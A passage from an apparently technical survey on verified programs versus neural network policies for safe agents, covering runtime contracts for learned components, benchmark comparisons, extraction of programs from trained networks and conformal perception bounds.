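2. Every earlier dose has already passed its peak, because the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. What remains of those doses can only decline.
3. The new dose adds at most p × N. By the contract, the total stays at or below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again.

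The proof therefore covers treatment of unlimited length, although Marabou checked only single doses. It also covers all allowed values of the patient's constants, even though Marabou checks the contract for one set of values at a time.

The theorem counts only the drug from the controller's own doses. If the patient already has some in the blood, the total omits whatever remains of it after the first dose. The same argument should extend to this case if the leftover drug only declines, but the published theorem doesn't cover it.

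Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the link between Marabou and Rocq must still be trusted. Vehicle doesn't supply a proof certificate for Rocq to check, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could make the axiom false, and Rocq would still accept the theorem. They hope to have Vehicle produce full certificates, which existing software already does for some other solvers.

The translation has already required one change to the contract, because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must now propose a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof counts any such dose as zero. The changed contract was proved sufficient in Rocq.

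The safety proof also guarantees little about the quality of treatment. A network that always prescribed almost nothing would satisfy the contract, even though the infection might kill the patient. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate the network's dosing, because they built it only to demonstrate the method. They note that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments, and a proof for such a model might need a different contract.

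### SEVerA: contracts for calls to a language model

No verifier can prove a useful contract for a large language model by analysing its weights, but software can check each output. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use this to build agent programs that call learned models. A language model acting as planner writes the agent program in Dafny and gives each call to a learned model its own contract. When the program runs, each call works as follows:

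1. Send the model its input and check the output against the contract.
2. If the output satisfies the contract, return it.
3. Otherwise, tell the model which conditions failed and let it try again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, return the output of a fallback, a short program without learned parts.

Dafny proves in advance that the fallback always satisfies the contract. It also proves that the whole agent program meets its specification if every call satisfies its contract. These proofs assume nothing about the learned model except that it returns an output of the right type.

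In one example, the task is to find a formula that fits noisy data, where the true formula is √(1.23x). The specification requires the answer to be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The planner proposed the formula a × x^d and had small neural networks choose a and d. Their contracts require a to be between 1 and 1.5, and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network returns a value outside its range, the fallback replaces it with the nearest allowed value.

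Any numbers in these ranges meet the specification. For x below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, preserves both bounds. Training could therefore adjust the networks freely, and it produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula. Dafny had already rejected the planner's proposed straight-line formula because that formula couldn't guarantee the required limits.

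Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four families of tasks. The table shows the rate of contract violations in brackets after each score.

| Task | Model alone | Best baseline | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny proof hints, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| Dafny proof hints, DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 53.6% (0%) |
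| Customer service, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| Maths word problems | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | 66.0% (0%) |

In the Dafny tasks, the contract lets an agent add hints to the program but not change it. In customer service, the agent mustn't break company rules, such as those on refunds. In the maths problems, its answer must be a valid expression. The fourth family of tasks was fitting formulas to data, and SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of the 35 problems. The formulas from two existing tools violated the specification on 31% to 63% of the problems, and where they didn't, their average error was higher than SEVerA's.

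The absence of violations follows from the design, so the scores are more informative. They were higher with the contracts than without them. When the planner worked without the contracts, the airline agent scored 44.7% and violated the rules in 25.5% of cases. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the contracts ruling out shortcuts, which pushes the planner towards better programs. But the airline test had only about 40 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks.

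The fallback supplied the final output in 2% to 22% of cases, most often for the airline agent. It rarely completes the task. For a Dafny program, it returns the original without any hints. Telling the model why an attempt failed raised the score on HumanEvalDafny from 88.8% to 97.0%.

People still have to trust the contract checker, the stated properties of the functions the agent uses, and the translation of the verified program from Dafny into Python. The contracts also don't limit time or the number of model calls. Five attempts may be acceptable for a refund request but not for a pendulum controller.

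### Retraining without a new proof

In each of the verified designs, the safety proof of the whole system relies only on a contract for the learned part. For the one-variable system, where any state with |x| ≤ 2 is safe, the contract is that the push u keeps the next state in that range:

−20 − 11x ≤ u ≤ 20 − 11x

Any policy that satisfies this contract is safe for unlimited time. A developer can therefore retrain the network without proving the whole system safe again, as long as the new network satisfies the contract.

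VerSAILLE and Vancomycert check this before the network is used. After retraining, the network verifier has to run again, but the proof in KeYmaera X or Rocq doesn't change. The agent needs no fallback and loses no time to checks while it runs. But the network may fail the check, as in six of the eight aircraft cases, or be too large for the verifier.

REVEL and SEVerA enforce the contract while the agent runs, so a retrained network needs no new check, whatever its size. For the one-variable system, software could replace any push that falls outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. In SEVerA's tests on maths problems, further training of the language model raised the score from 53.2% to 66.0%, still without violations and without any change to the proof.

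A new proof is needed if the environment model or the safety specification changes, because the contract was derived from them. Software must also be able to check the contract. In the maths problems, software can check whether an answer is a valid expression but not whether it is correct, and about a third of the answers that satisfied the contract were wrong.

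## What programs and networks cost in performance

A safe agent can still do its task badly, so a developer choosing between a program and a network also needs to know how well each performs. Several teams have tried both on the same task. In most of these experiments, though, the program and the network also differed in ways other than their form, and those differences sometimes explain the result.

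### Lap times and crashes

In 2018, Verma and colleagues compared the lap times of programs found by NDPS with those of neural networks in the racing simulator TORCS. They trained both on one track and tested them on two others, once with an easy training track and once with a hard one. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour and colleagues compare those lap times with new ones from networks trained with a more cautious reward. The numbers in brackets show how many of these networks finished each unseen track.

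| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (easy, training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (hard, training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (unseen) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

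The original networks took 11% less time than the programs on the easy training track and 31% less on the hard one. On the unseen tracks, the networks all crashed, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres on average, while the programs finished. This looked like evidence that programs generalise better, meaning they perform better in conditions that weren't part of training.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment was

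βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, d is its distance from the centre line and β is 1. For a car pointing straight along the track, this simplifies to V(β − |d|), so driving faster pays as long as |d| is less than β. Lowering β to 0.5 halves the distance from the centre at which speed starts to cost reward.

With the lower β, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easy training track, and 4 of 15 learned the hard one. Between 69% and 100% of these networks also finished each unseen track. They were faster than the programs on the hard track and on both of its test tracks.

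Using a network therefore did not make the crashes in 2018 inevitable, but the cautious reward made training unreliable. At these rates, a developer would need two or three attempts on average to get a network that completes the easy track, and about four for the hard one. Repeating the training is a minor burden in simulation but could be a major one on a physical machine.

The evidence about speed is incomplete because Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for the original reward from the 2018 paper instead of retraining those networks. Other changes in training may therefore account for part of the improvement. The team also conjectures that the programs would also have crashed if the search had found faster ones, but they didn't test this.

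### A narrower view of the grid

Karel is a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. An earlier team trained programs and networks on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested them on grids of 100×100. The programs, found by a method called LEAPS, lost much less performance on the larger grids. But a Karel program can check only a few facts, such as whether the cell in front is clear, while the main network received the entire grid.

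Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local facts plus its own last action, and trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table gives each policy's average score on the small grids and then on the large one. The maximum score is 1.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
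| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The network with the local view generalised perfectly on four of the five tasks, and on two of those it did far better than the programs. On Harvester, both kinds of policy failed at the larger size. A local view helps because it encourages strategies that work in a maze of any size, such as following the right-hand wall. Having the last action as an input also helps the network, for example on a staircase, where the surrounding cells can look the same whether the robot is going up or down. A program doesn't need that input, because its position in its code can record what the robot was doing.

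This comparison may favour the network. Rajabpour and colleagues chose its training settings from up to 216 combinations, whereas the programs' scores date from 2021. Even so, the claim that programs generalise better has much less support than it seemed to. On the race tracks and four of the Karel tasks, a developer could make a network generalise as well by making it act more cautiously or giving it less input.

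Programs compare better with networks on a parking task, in which a car has to leave a space between two others and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. Six of 15 networks succeeded from all 100 training positions, but none succeeded from all 100 test positions. Only two of 30 programs had a perfect record in training, and two had one in the test. Averaged over all policies and positions, the networks' success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the test, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The networks' test average is slightly higher, but a developer deploys only one policy, and any network chosen for its perfect training record would have failed from some test positions.

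Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a clearer advantage on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with so few walls that following a wall doesn't lead to the goal. A language model evolved a program that uses breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of cells and explores them in order of distance. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of 20×20 and 100×100 cells, while recurrent networks averaged about 0.1 on both. But the program could read the positions of the goal and every wall, whereas the networks sensed only their surroundings. The comparison therefore has the same flaw that the paper found in the Karel work, this time in the program's favour.

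### A simulated landing

Guo and colleagues compared their 59-line Lunar Lander program with a PPO network of about 10,000 parameters. Each used about a million simulated steps. The program had a lower average reward than the network (144 versus 214) but succeeded in more episodes (70% versus 60%). The researchers concluded that evolved code is more reliable where safety matters.

The figures don't support that. An episode counts as a success if its reward reaches 200, so a landing without a crash can still count as a failure. If the successful episodes averaged 240 for both policies, the unsuccessful ones would have averaged about −81 for the program and 175 for the network. Since a crash subtracts 100 points, the program's failures would probably include crashes, while many of the network's could be landings that narrowly missed the threshold. Whatever the successes averaged, the program's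 failures can't have averaged more than 12.

The difference in success rates may also be luck, because 70% means only seven successes in ten episodes. A policy with a long-run success rate of 60% would succeed at least seven times in 38% of ten-episode tests. The score of 144 comes from the best program in one long search, and a search that keeps whichever program scored highest over ten episodes tends to keep lucky ones. Five shorter searches averaged a score of 67 and a success rate of 40%.

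The network may have been a weak baseline, since Guo and colleagues trained it with default settings. In the DiPRL experiments, Hu and colleagues trained a PPO network that averaged 283 on an earlier version of Lunar Lander, and a program that averaged 260. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but that 8% loss of reward is much smaller than the 33% loss in Guo and colleagues' study. The program in that study may also have been weak, because an older language model wrote it. The study used a single benchmark and included no formal proof, so it can't show how much reward a verified program would lose.

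Hu and colleagues also gave programs and networks the same training budget on other tasks. Higher scores are better on all of them, and each score is an average over three runs.

| Task | PPO network | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −80 |
| Mountain car | −99 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | 724 |
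| Pusher2D | −87 | −79 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | 220 |

On the first five tasks, the agent chooses from a short list of actions, and the program ties or loses by a modest margin. On the last three, which require continuous movements, the program wins, by a wide margin on two of them. A large enough network could imitate these programs closely, so the networks' low scores reflect a failure of training, not a limit on what networks can do. Hu and colleagues note that plain PPO is known to perform poorly on such tasks. A stronger training method might reverse the result.

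### Choosing among the same scheduling rules

Most of these comparisons gave the program and the network different information or different building blocks. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) avoided this in an experiment on job-shop scheduling. In this problem, a factory has to process a set of jobs, each of which visits the machines in a fixed order, and finish them all as early as possible. Factories often choose the next job with a simple rule, such as taking the one with the shortest next operation.

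Their method, ProRL, searches for a program that switches between five such rules. One result was:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0
then take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0
then take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how much machines differ in load, jobs in remaining time, and operations in length. A PPO network received the same five numbers and chose among the same five rules. The table shows how much longer each method's schedules took than the best known schedules.

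| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO network | ProRL program | Neural scheduler GM | CP-SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The program beat the PPO network at all 16 sizes in the main benchmarks. It trained in 22 minutes on average, compared with 70 for the network. At most sizes, a program found in 100 practice runs, which took under a minute, was better than a network trained on 10,000.

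The program and the network had the same inputs and actions but were trained differently. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard to identify with PPO which of many decisions helped. ProRL adjusts the whole program and keeps changes that improve the final result, so the delay matters less. A network could be trained that way too, but it has about 4,900 parameters, while the program above has 12. Trial and error works much better with 12 parameters, so part of the program's advantage comes from its form.

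Networks that do more than choose among five rules perform better. GM, which generates 512 complete schedules and keeps the best, beat the program at 12 of the 16 sizes. These networks need more computing power, and people can't read their decisions as conditions and rules.

Hu and colleagues trained each program on the same set of jobs it had to schedule, so the results don't show whether the programs generalise to other jobs. If a factory has to search for a new program for every set of jobs, it could run an ordinary solver instead. Given an hour per problem, the solver CP-SAT beat the program at every size except the largest. But CP-SAT returns a schedule without a readable rule that a manager could adjust.

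### Atari games from a list of objects

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs for six Atari games and revise them based on how they played. After 20 million steps of training, PPO scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs were still ahead on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs needed far less practice. The best Pong program appeared after seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps.

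An early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by eight points. A record of the game showed that the paddle kept arriving late, so the model rewrote the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later. The new program finished the next game 18 points ahead. A person who knows the game would make the same correction, whereas PPO has to learn it from the score.

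Separate software gave the programs a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities instead of the screen image, which removes much of the difficulty of the task. The experiment isolates the effect of writing the policy as code only if the network gets the same list. Each reported score is from the best single episode of a run. Performance varied a lot between revisions, and 72% of episodes scored below the best so far, so the final program's average over repeated games could be lower.

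### Code in production

Engineers at Google have chosen a program over a network for a task that runs across the company's data centres. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves programs with language models, found a formula for assigning computing jobs to machines. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

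and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when c equals m. The formula therefore favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9. Jobs like this one would use up the second machine's processors and leave much of its memory unusable.

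According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easy to read, debug, predict and deploy. The 0.7% is the gain over the previous formula, though, and Google hasn't published a score for the neural alternative.

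The scheduler also limits the damage a bad formula could do. It ranks only machines that have already passed a check for enough room, so a poor choice wastes capacity but doesn't overload a machine. A network would have had the same protection, so safety probably wasn't the deciding reason for using a formula instead.

In later uses listed in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. It also improved the rules by which the database Spanner reorganises its files, cutting the extra data written to storage by 20%. For the logistics company FM Logistic, it found a routing algorithm 10.4% more efficient than the previous one, and Google Cloud reports that the Polish pilot is now in production. These cases show that evolved code can beat carefully tuned code at a commercial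 scale. None of them includes a comparison with a neural policy, and the list may omit failures, which a company has little reason to publicise.

The same agent has also improved neural networks. On a problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a trained network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. So automated research that works by writing code can still produce a network.

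### Costs other than reward

Besides earning less reward, a policy may make decisions more slowly or take more work to design or prove safe. A policy that does well on one of these four measures may do badly on another.

Programs usually run faster than networks. Ahmed and colleagues measured 11.4 microseconds per decision for their programs and 76.5 for the PPO network, though the programs' time excludes extracting the list of objects from the image. Both times are under 1% of the time available to a controller that acts a hundred times a second, so the difference matters mainly for small processors or much faster tasks. Asking a language model to choose each action took 1.29 seconds, which would be too slow for most control tasks.

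Design work is harder to measure because it happens before the experiment starts. People had to choose the five features and five rules for the scheduling program and build the software that finds objects in Atari images. Networks also require design work, such as the cautious racing reward and the 216 training settings for Karel.

Evidence from robotics suggests that better language models reduce the design work for programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a benchmark on which models wrote better robot programs when people supplied higher-level building blocks. When the models had to write a program in one pass, none matched the human-written programs, which averaged 88.5%. In another experiment, a library of ready-made skills raised a weaker model's success rate from 11% to 63%. But the strongest model's rate fell from 92%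 to 61% when it had to rely on such skills alone, so building blocks can lower the success rate of a model that could have written something better itself.

In nearly all these comparisons, the policy whose reward was measured had no safety proof, whether it was a program or a network. *Scheduling That Speaks* uses the term "policy verification" for a plot showing that the program's decisions form neat clusters. Proving a policy safe takes time and can also lower its reward, as happened when König and colleagues trained cart-pole trees to be easier to verify. Zhu and colleagues made one of the few comparisons that include a proof, and their verified cart-pole program took almost three times as long to settle as a network behind a verified shield.

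### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the representation alone, a comparison must give the program and the network the same observations, including any hand-made features, and the same actions. If the task requires memory, both need a way to remember. Both should also have the same reward, number of simulated steps and tuning effort, and each should be compared with the strongest available version of the other.

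The one-variable system from the hand proof shows why the last condition matters. Starting from x = 1, the program u = −3x needs 21 steps to bring x below 0.01. A network that did it in one step would look far better, but only because the program's constant was poorly chosen. The program u = −11x also does it in one step, and the same proof covers it, since u = −kx is safe for any k between 1 and 21.

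Experimenters should decide in advance how to select the final policy from several runs, then test it on episodes not used in the selection. They also need about 350 episodes per policy to detect a difference between success rates of 70% and 60% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

For a safety-critical agent, the program and the network being compared should also meet the same specification in the same environment model, with equally strong guarantees. The comparison would then be between a verified program and a certified or shielded network, and should include any reward that either one lost to obtain its proof.

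A developer may care less about representations than about which process produces the better agent for the money. In that case, the comparison shouldn't equalize the training methods, because ease of training is one of the advantages a program or a network can have. ProRL's advantage over PPO counts in full, for instance, even if a different training method would have helped the network. The comparison should instead equalize total cost, including the designers' time, failed training runs, calls to language models and the proof. The better choice then depends on the task. Guo and colleagues point out that in simulation, steps are cheap and the 200 calls to a language model are the main expense of evolving a program. On a physical robot, where every trial takes time and can break something, a search that needs fewer trials could easily save more than the calls cost.

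## Skills that resist being written as programs

Developers could choose between a program and a network for every task compared so far, but for some skills they have only the network. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, gives the example of a physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket. The physicist can usually write the method as a program, but can't do the same for the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

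A skill can be hard to write as verified code because nobody knows a short program for it, or because nobody can formally specify the right answer. The board game Go has only the first problem, since its rules define a win exactly but the strongest programs rely on neural networks. Face recognition has both. Whether an image shows a particular person depends on who was in front of the camera, so a formal definition would need a mathematical model of how faces, light and lenses produce pixels.

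Without a specification of a skill, it is as impossible to prove that a neural network performs it correctly as it is for a program. Verifiers can still prove a substitute property, such as that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged. But that property can hold even if the network mistakes a stranger for someone's mother, and the proof then guarantees the same mistake on all the slightly changed images it covers.

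### The extractability conjecture

Tegmark's plan to deploy verified code instead of networks depends on finding programs for more skills. He conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, just as people can write a modest fraction of what they know as software while cats can write none. If so, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as provably safe code.

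The conjecture is hard to test as stated, because nobody has defined how to count knowledge. A more capable network might write more of its skills as code but acquire even more that it can't write as code, so the amount of extractable knowledge would grow while the fraction would fall. A developer mainly needs to know whether one particular skill can be written as a program.

Testing the idea task by task is easier. Researchers could pick tasks that networks do well, have successive generations of AI models write programs for them, and measure how close each program comes to the network's score. Only programs with a safety proof should count, since the plan requires one. The conjecture would gain support if programs matched the networks on many tasks, including perception. It would lose support if programs remained worse at perception while the models improved at everything else, or if programs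 matched the networks only by becoming too long to verify.

A program that a model reproduces from its training data is weak evidence for the conjecture, which concerns what the network itself has learned. The program's origin doesn't matter to a developer who just wants a safe agent.

### Programs taken out of trained networks

A stricter test starts with a trained network and extracts the program from its weights. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update their hidden state after each. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

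1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states, group them into clusters, and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. Search for short formulas that give the next label and the output.

For step 3, suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 0.2 + 1.5k, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The software can then work with k instead of the decimals.

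In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. One bit was the latest digit of the answer and the other was the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program repeats these two lines:

```
output ← carry XOR c XOR d
carry  ← 1 if carry + c + d > 1, else 0
```

The program adds binary numbers by the method people use on paper. Michaud and colleagues proved in Dafny that it adds any two correctly, which testing could not have shown.

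MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as running totals and simple physics calculations. The networks were tiny, with 16 tasks needing only one number in the hidden state and the largest needing 81. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks when given examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. That comparison is nearly three years old, and a current language model would probably do much better. The benchmark also left out every task that a recurrent network couldn't learn perfectly.

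Some extractions failed because the network's memory was too noisy to sort into clean clusters. Others failed because the network stored a continuous quantity, as in the task of finding the most common number in a list.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) succeeded on a very similar task, finding the most common character in a string, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their software translates a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, into a language whose operations mirror a transformer's, then removes everything that has little effect on the answers. For one four-layer network, the full translation was 16,201,616 lines long, and pruning reduced it to three. The short program computes how often each character has appeared and picks the most frequent.

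The method worked mainly on networks that generalise. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 characters and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network generalised to the longer inputs, and for nine of 14 similar tasks with formal languages. They extracted none for the six tasks on which the networks failed to generalise. A network that has learned a general rule may contain a short program, but one that relies on many special cases may not. If more intelligent networks rely more on general rules, these results support Tegmark's conjecture, but only for skills that have such rules.

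An extraction counted as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a property proved of the program may not hold for the network. This doesn't matter if the developer deploys the program instead, but the program may perform worse than the network.

Another approach is to design the network so that programs can be extracted from it. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from one such network, the "Discrete Transformer".

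For full language models, researchers have replaced only parts of the network with code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each word draws on other words. A language model wrote Python programs to predict each head's pattern from the text alone. The best programs' average match was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for the larger TinyLlama and 79% for the still larger Llama-3B, where 100% is a perfect match. This rise would fit the growth that Tegmark predicts, but it is doubtful because an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the two smaller models and describes Llama's matches as weaker than GPT-2's.

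Hayes and colleagues could replace 30–40% of the attention heads with programs without much effect on question-answering scores. In GPT-2, however, deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly half were gone. The programs therefore work best for the heads that matter least to the model's performance. They also reproduce only a head's attention pattern, and the rest of the calculation remains neural.

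The most complete extraction came from a network whose weights were written directly instead of trained. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a miniature version of the game Breakout, and Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays it. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, the translation recovered a program that Astra had put into the weights. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were non-zero, and they encoded explicit rules for predicting where the ball will land and moving the paddle there.

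Trained networks were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra only the weights. Astra reliably worked out the layout of the board but missed most of the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes but not the action that hits a mole.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists distilling learned algorithms into code as a research direction, but describes current methods of this general kind as neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

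### Do rich environments need learned components?

Methods that construct a correct policy from a logical specification need an explicit, finite model of the environment and have to explore it exhaustively. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) concludes that these methods are impractical in the open-ended, uncertain domains where learning does best.

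This is a good objection to exhaustive search, but there are other ways to produce and verify a program. A coding agent doesn't visit every state, and a barrier function covers infinitely many states with one formula. The lack of a good environment model is a more lasting problem. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the model has no data on the forklifts that use the shortcut. A proof based on that model would be equally misleading for a program and a network. Delgrange doesn't want to abandon programs either, and proposes that language models write small programs describing unfamiliar surroundings and that a verifier check those programs.

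For planning and control, large generated programs have gone further than many people expected. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 write policies that contained no neural network, study recordings of their failures and revise the code. On Atari Breakout, one version got stuck at 387 points because it kept sending the ball around a loop that hit no more bricks. The agent found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the aim when the score has not risen for a while. After further changes, the program reached the maximum score of 864.

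The agent also wrote a program for a simulated four-legged robot. A rhythmic gait scored about 2,300, and adding a planner that simulates the robot's next few movements raised the score above 6,000, a typical score for networks trained by reinforcement learning. The planner needs a physics simulator while the robot moves, so the method may not transfer easily to a real machine. Results on 57 Atari games were uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long plans, one program scored 400 points by playing a fixed sequence of 86 moves, almost without reacting to events in the game.

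Newer models also write better game programs. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly failed to write good programs for three miniature Atari games. By July 2026, Opus 5 had written a Breakout program that scored 580, more than any of the networks Astra wrote for the game. This fits the conjecture, though the models had the games' source code and may have used it to work out the strategies.

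The case for learned components is strongest in perception. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with pure Python code. Weng's agent did write code that finds the ball and paddle in Breakout by their colours, and code that plays a first-person shooter from the screen using conventional image processing, but game graphics vary far less than photographs.

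Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any images or using tools. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size. Astra can presumably read digits in an image but, like the physicist who recognises a face, can't explain how. The test was hard because Astra had to write weights instead of code and got no feedback.

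A very short program that compares each image with the average image of each digit does better, scoring 82%. But most of its skill comes from those ten averages, which contain 7,840 numbers computed from examples. A program becomes more like a neural network as it relies more on such numbers.

### A program of a million lines

If coding agents keep adding rules, their programs may grow too long for anyone to read. Reading a million lines at ten lines a minute would take almost ten months of full-time work, and the reader would still have to figure out how distant parts of the program affect each other.

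The number of lines is only a rough guide to how hard a program is to understand. The number of connected parts someone has to consider when making a change matters more. Weng suggests that a well-organised 500-line policy can be easier to maintain than an 80-line one in which every line affects every other. Weng also expects a program that only accumulates patches to eventually become too tangled even for the coding agent.

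Turning a network into code doesn't by itself make it clearer. The pendulum network's 48,680 connection weights could become 48,680 lines with one multiplication each, and the result would be just as hard to understand and verify. Even a short program can be obscure. When Michaud and colleagues skipped the simplification step, the program MIPS produced for adding the last five numbers in a list updated five variables using constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With simplification, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

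A million-line program can still be easier to verify than a network if it consists of small functions, each with its own specification. People can then read the specifications that matter for safety and let a verifier check the code. Proof checkers can handle very long proofs, as Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis showed. A developer can also repair one function and re-prove only that function, provided its specification stays the same. But someone has to find all the specifications and invariants that connect the parts, and AI systems struggled with this in the tests on whole software repositories.

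The main loss with a million-line program is human review, because reviewers could easily miss a foolish rule that the specification doesn't forbid. If the program also lacks a proof, a developer should run it behind a shield, as they would an untrusted network.

### Neural perception with a verified controller

An agent with a camera can use learning only for perception. A neural network estimates a few numbers from each image, such as the agent's position, and a verified program chooses the action. Weng recommends a similar division for robots, with small networks for perception and code for rules and safety limits.

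The one-variable system shows what a proof can then establish. The state changes by x′ = x + 0.1(x + u), and any state with |x| > 2 is unsafe. The program u = −3x now receives a camera-based estimate x + e, where e is the perception error. The closed loop becomes

x′ = x + 0.1(x − 3(x + e)) = 0.8x − 0.3e

If the perception error is never larger than ε in either direction, a state with |x| ≤ 2 leads to one of size at most 1.6 + 0.3ε, which is within the limit as long as ε is at most 4/3. The system therefore stays safe forever if the error never exceeds 4/3. The proof assumes that the network meets this bound, so it doesn't have to describe pixels.

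The developer still has to show that the network's estimate stays within the required distance of the true position. This requirement is clear, but proving that the network meets it would require a model of every image the camera could take at each position. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that verification tools scale poorly when they have to handle individual pixels, especially in closed loops. Developers therefore usually measure the error on test images for which another instrument has recorded the true position.

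Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a guarantee without any assumptions about the network. Suppose a developer ranks the errors on 999 test images from smallest to largest. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th test error.

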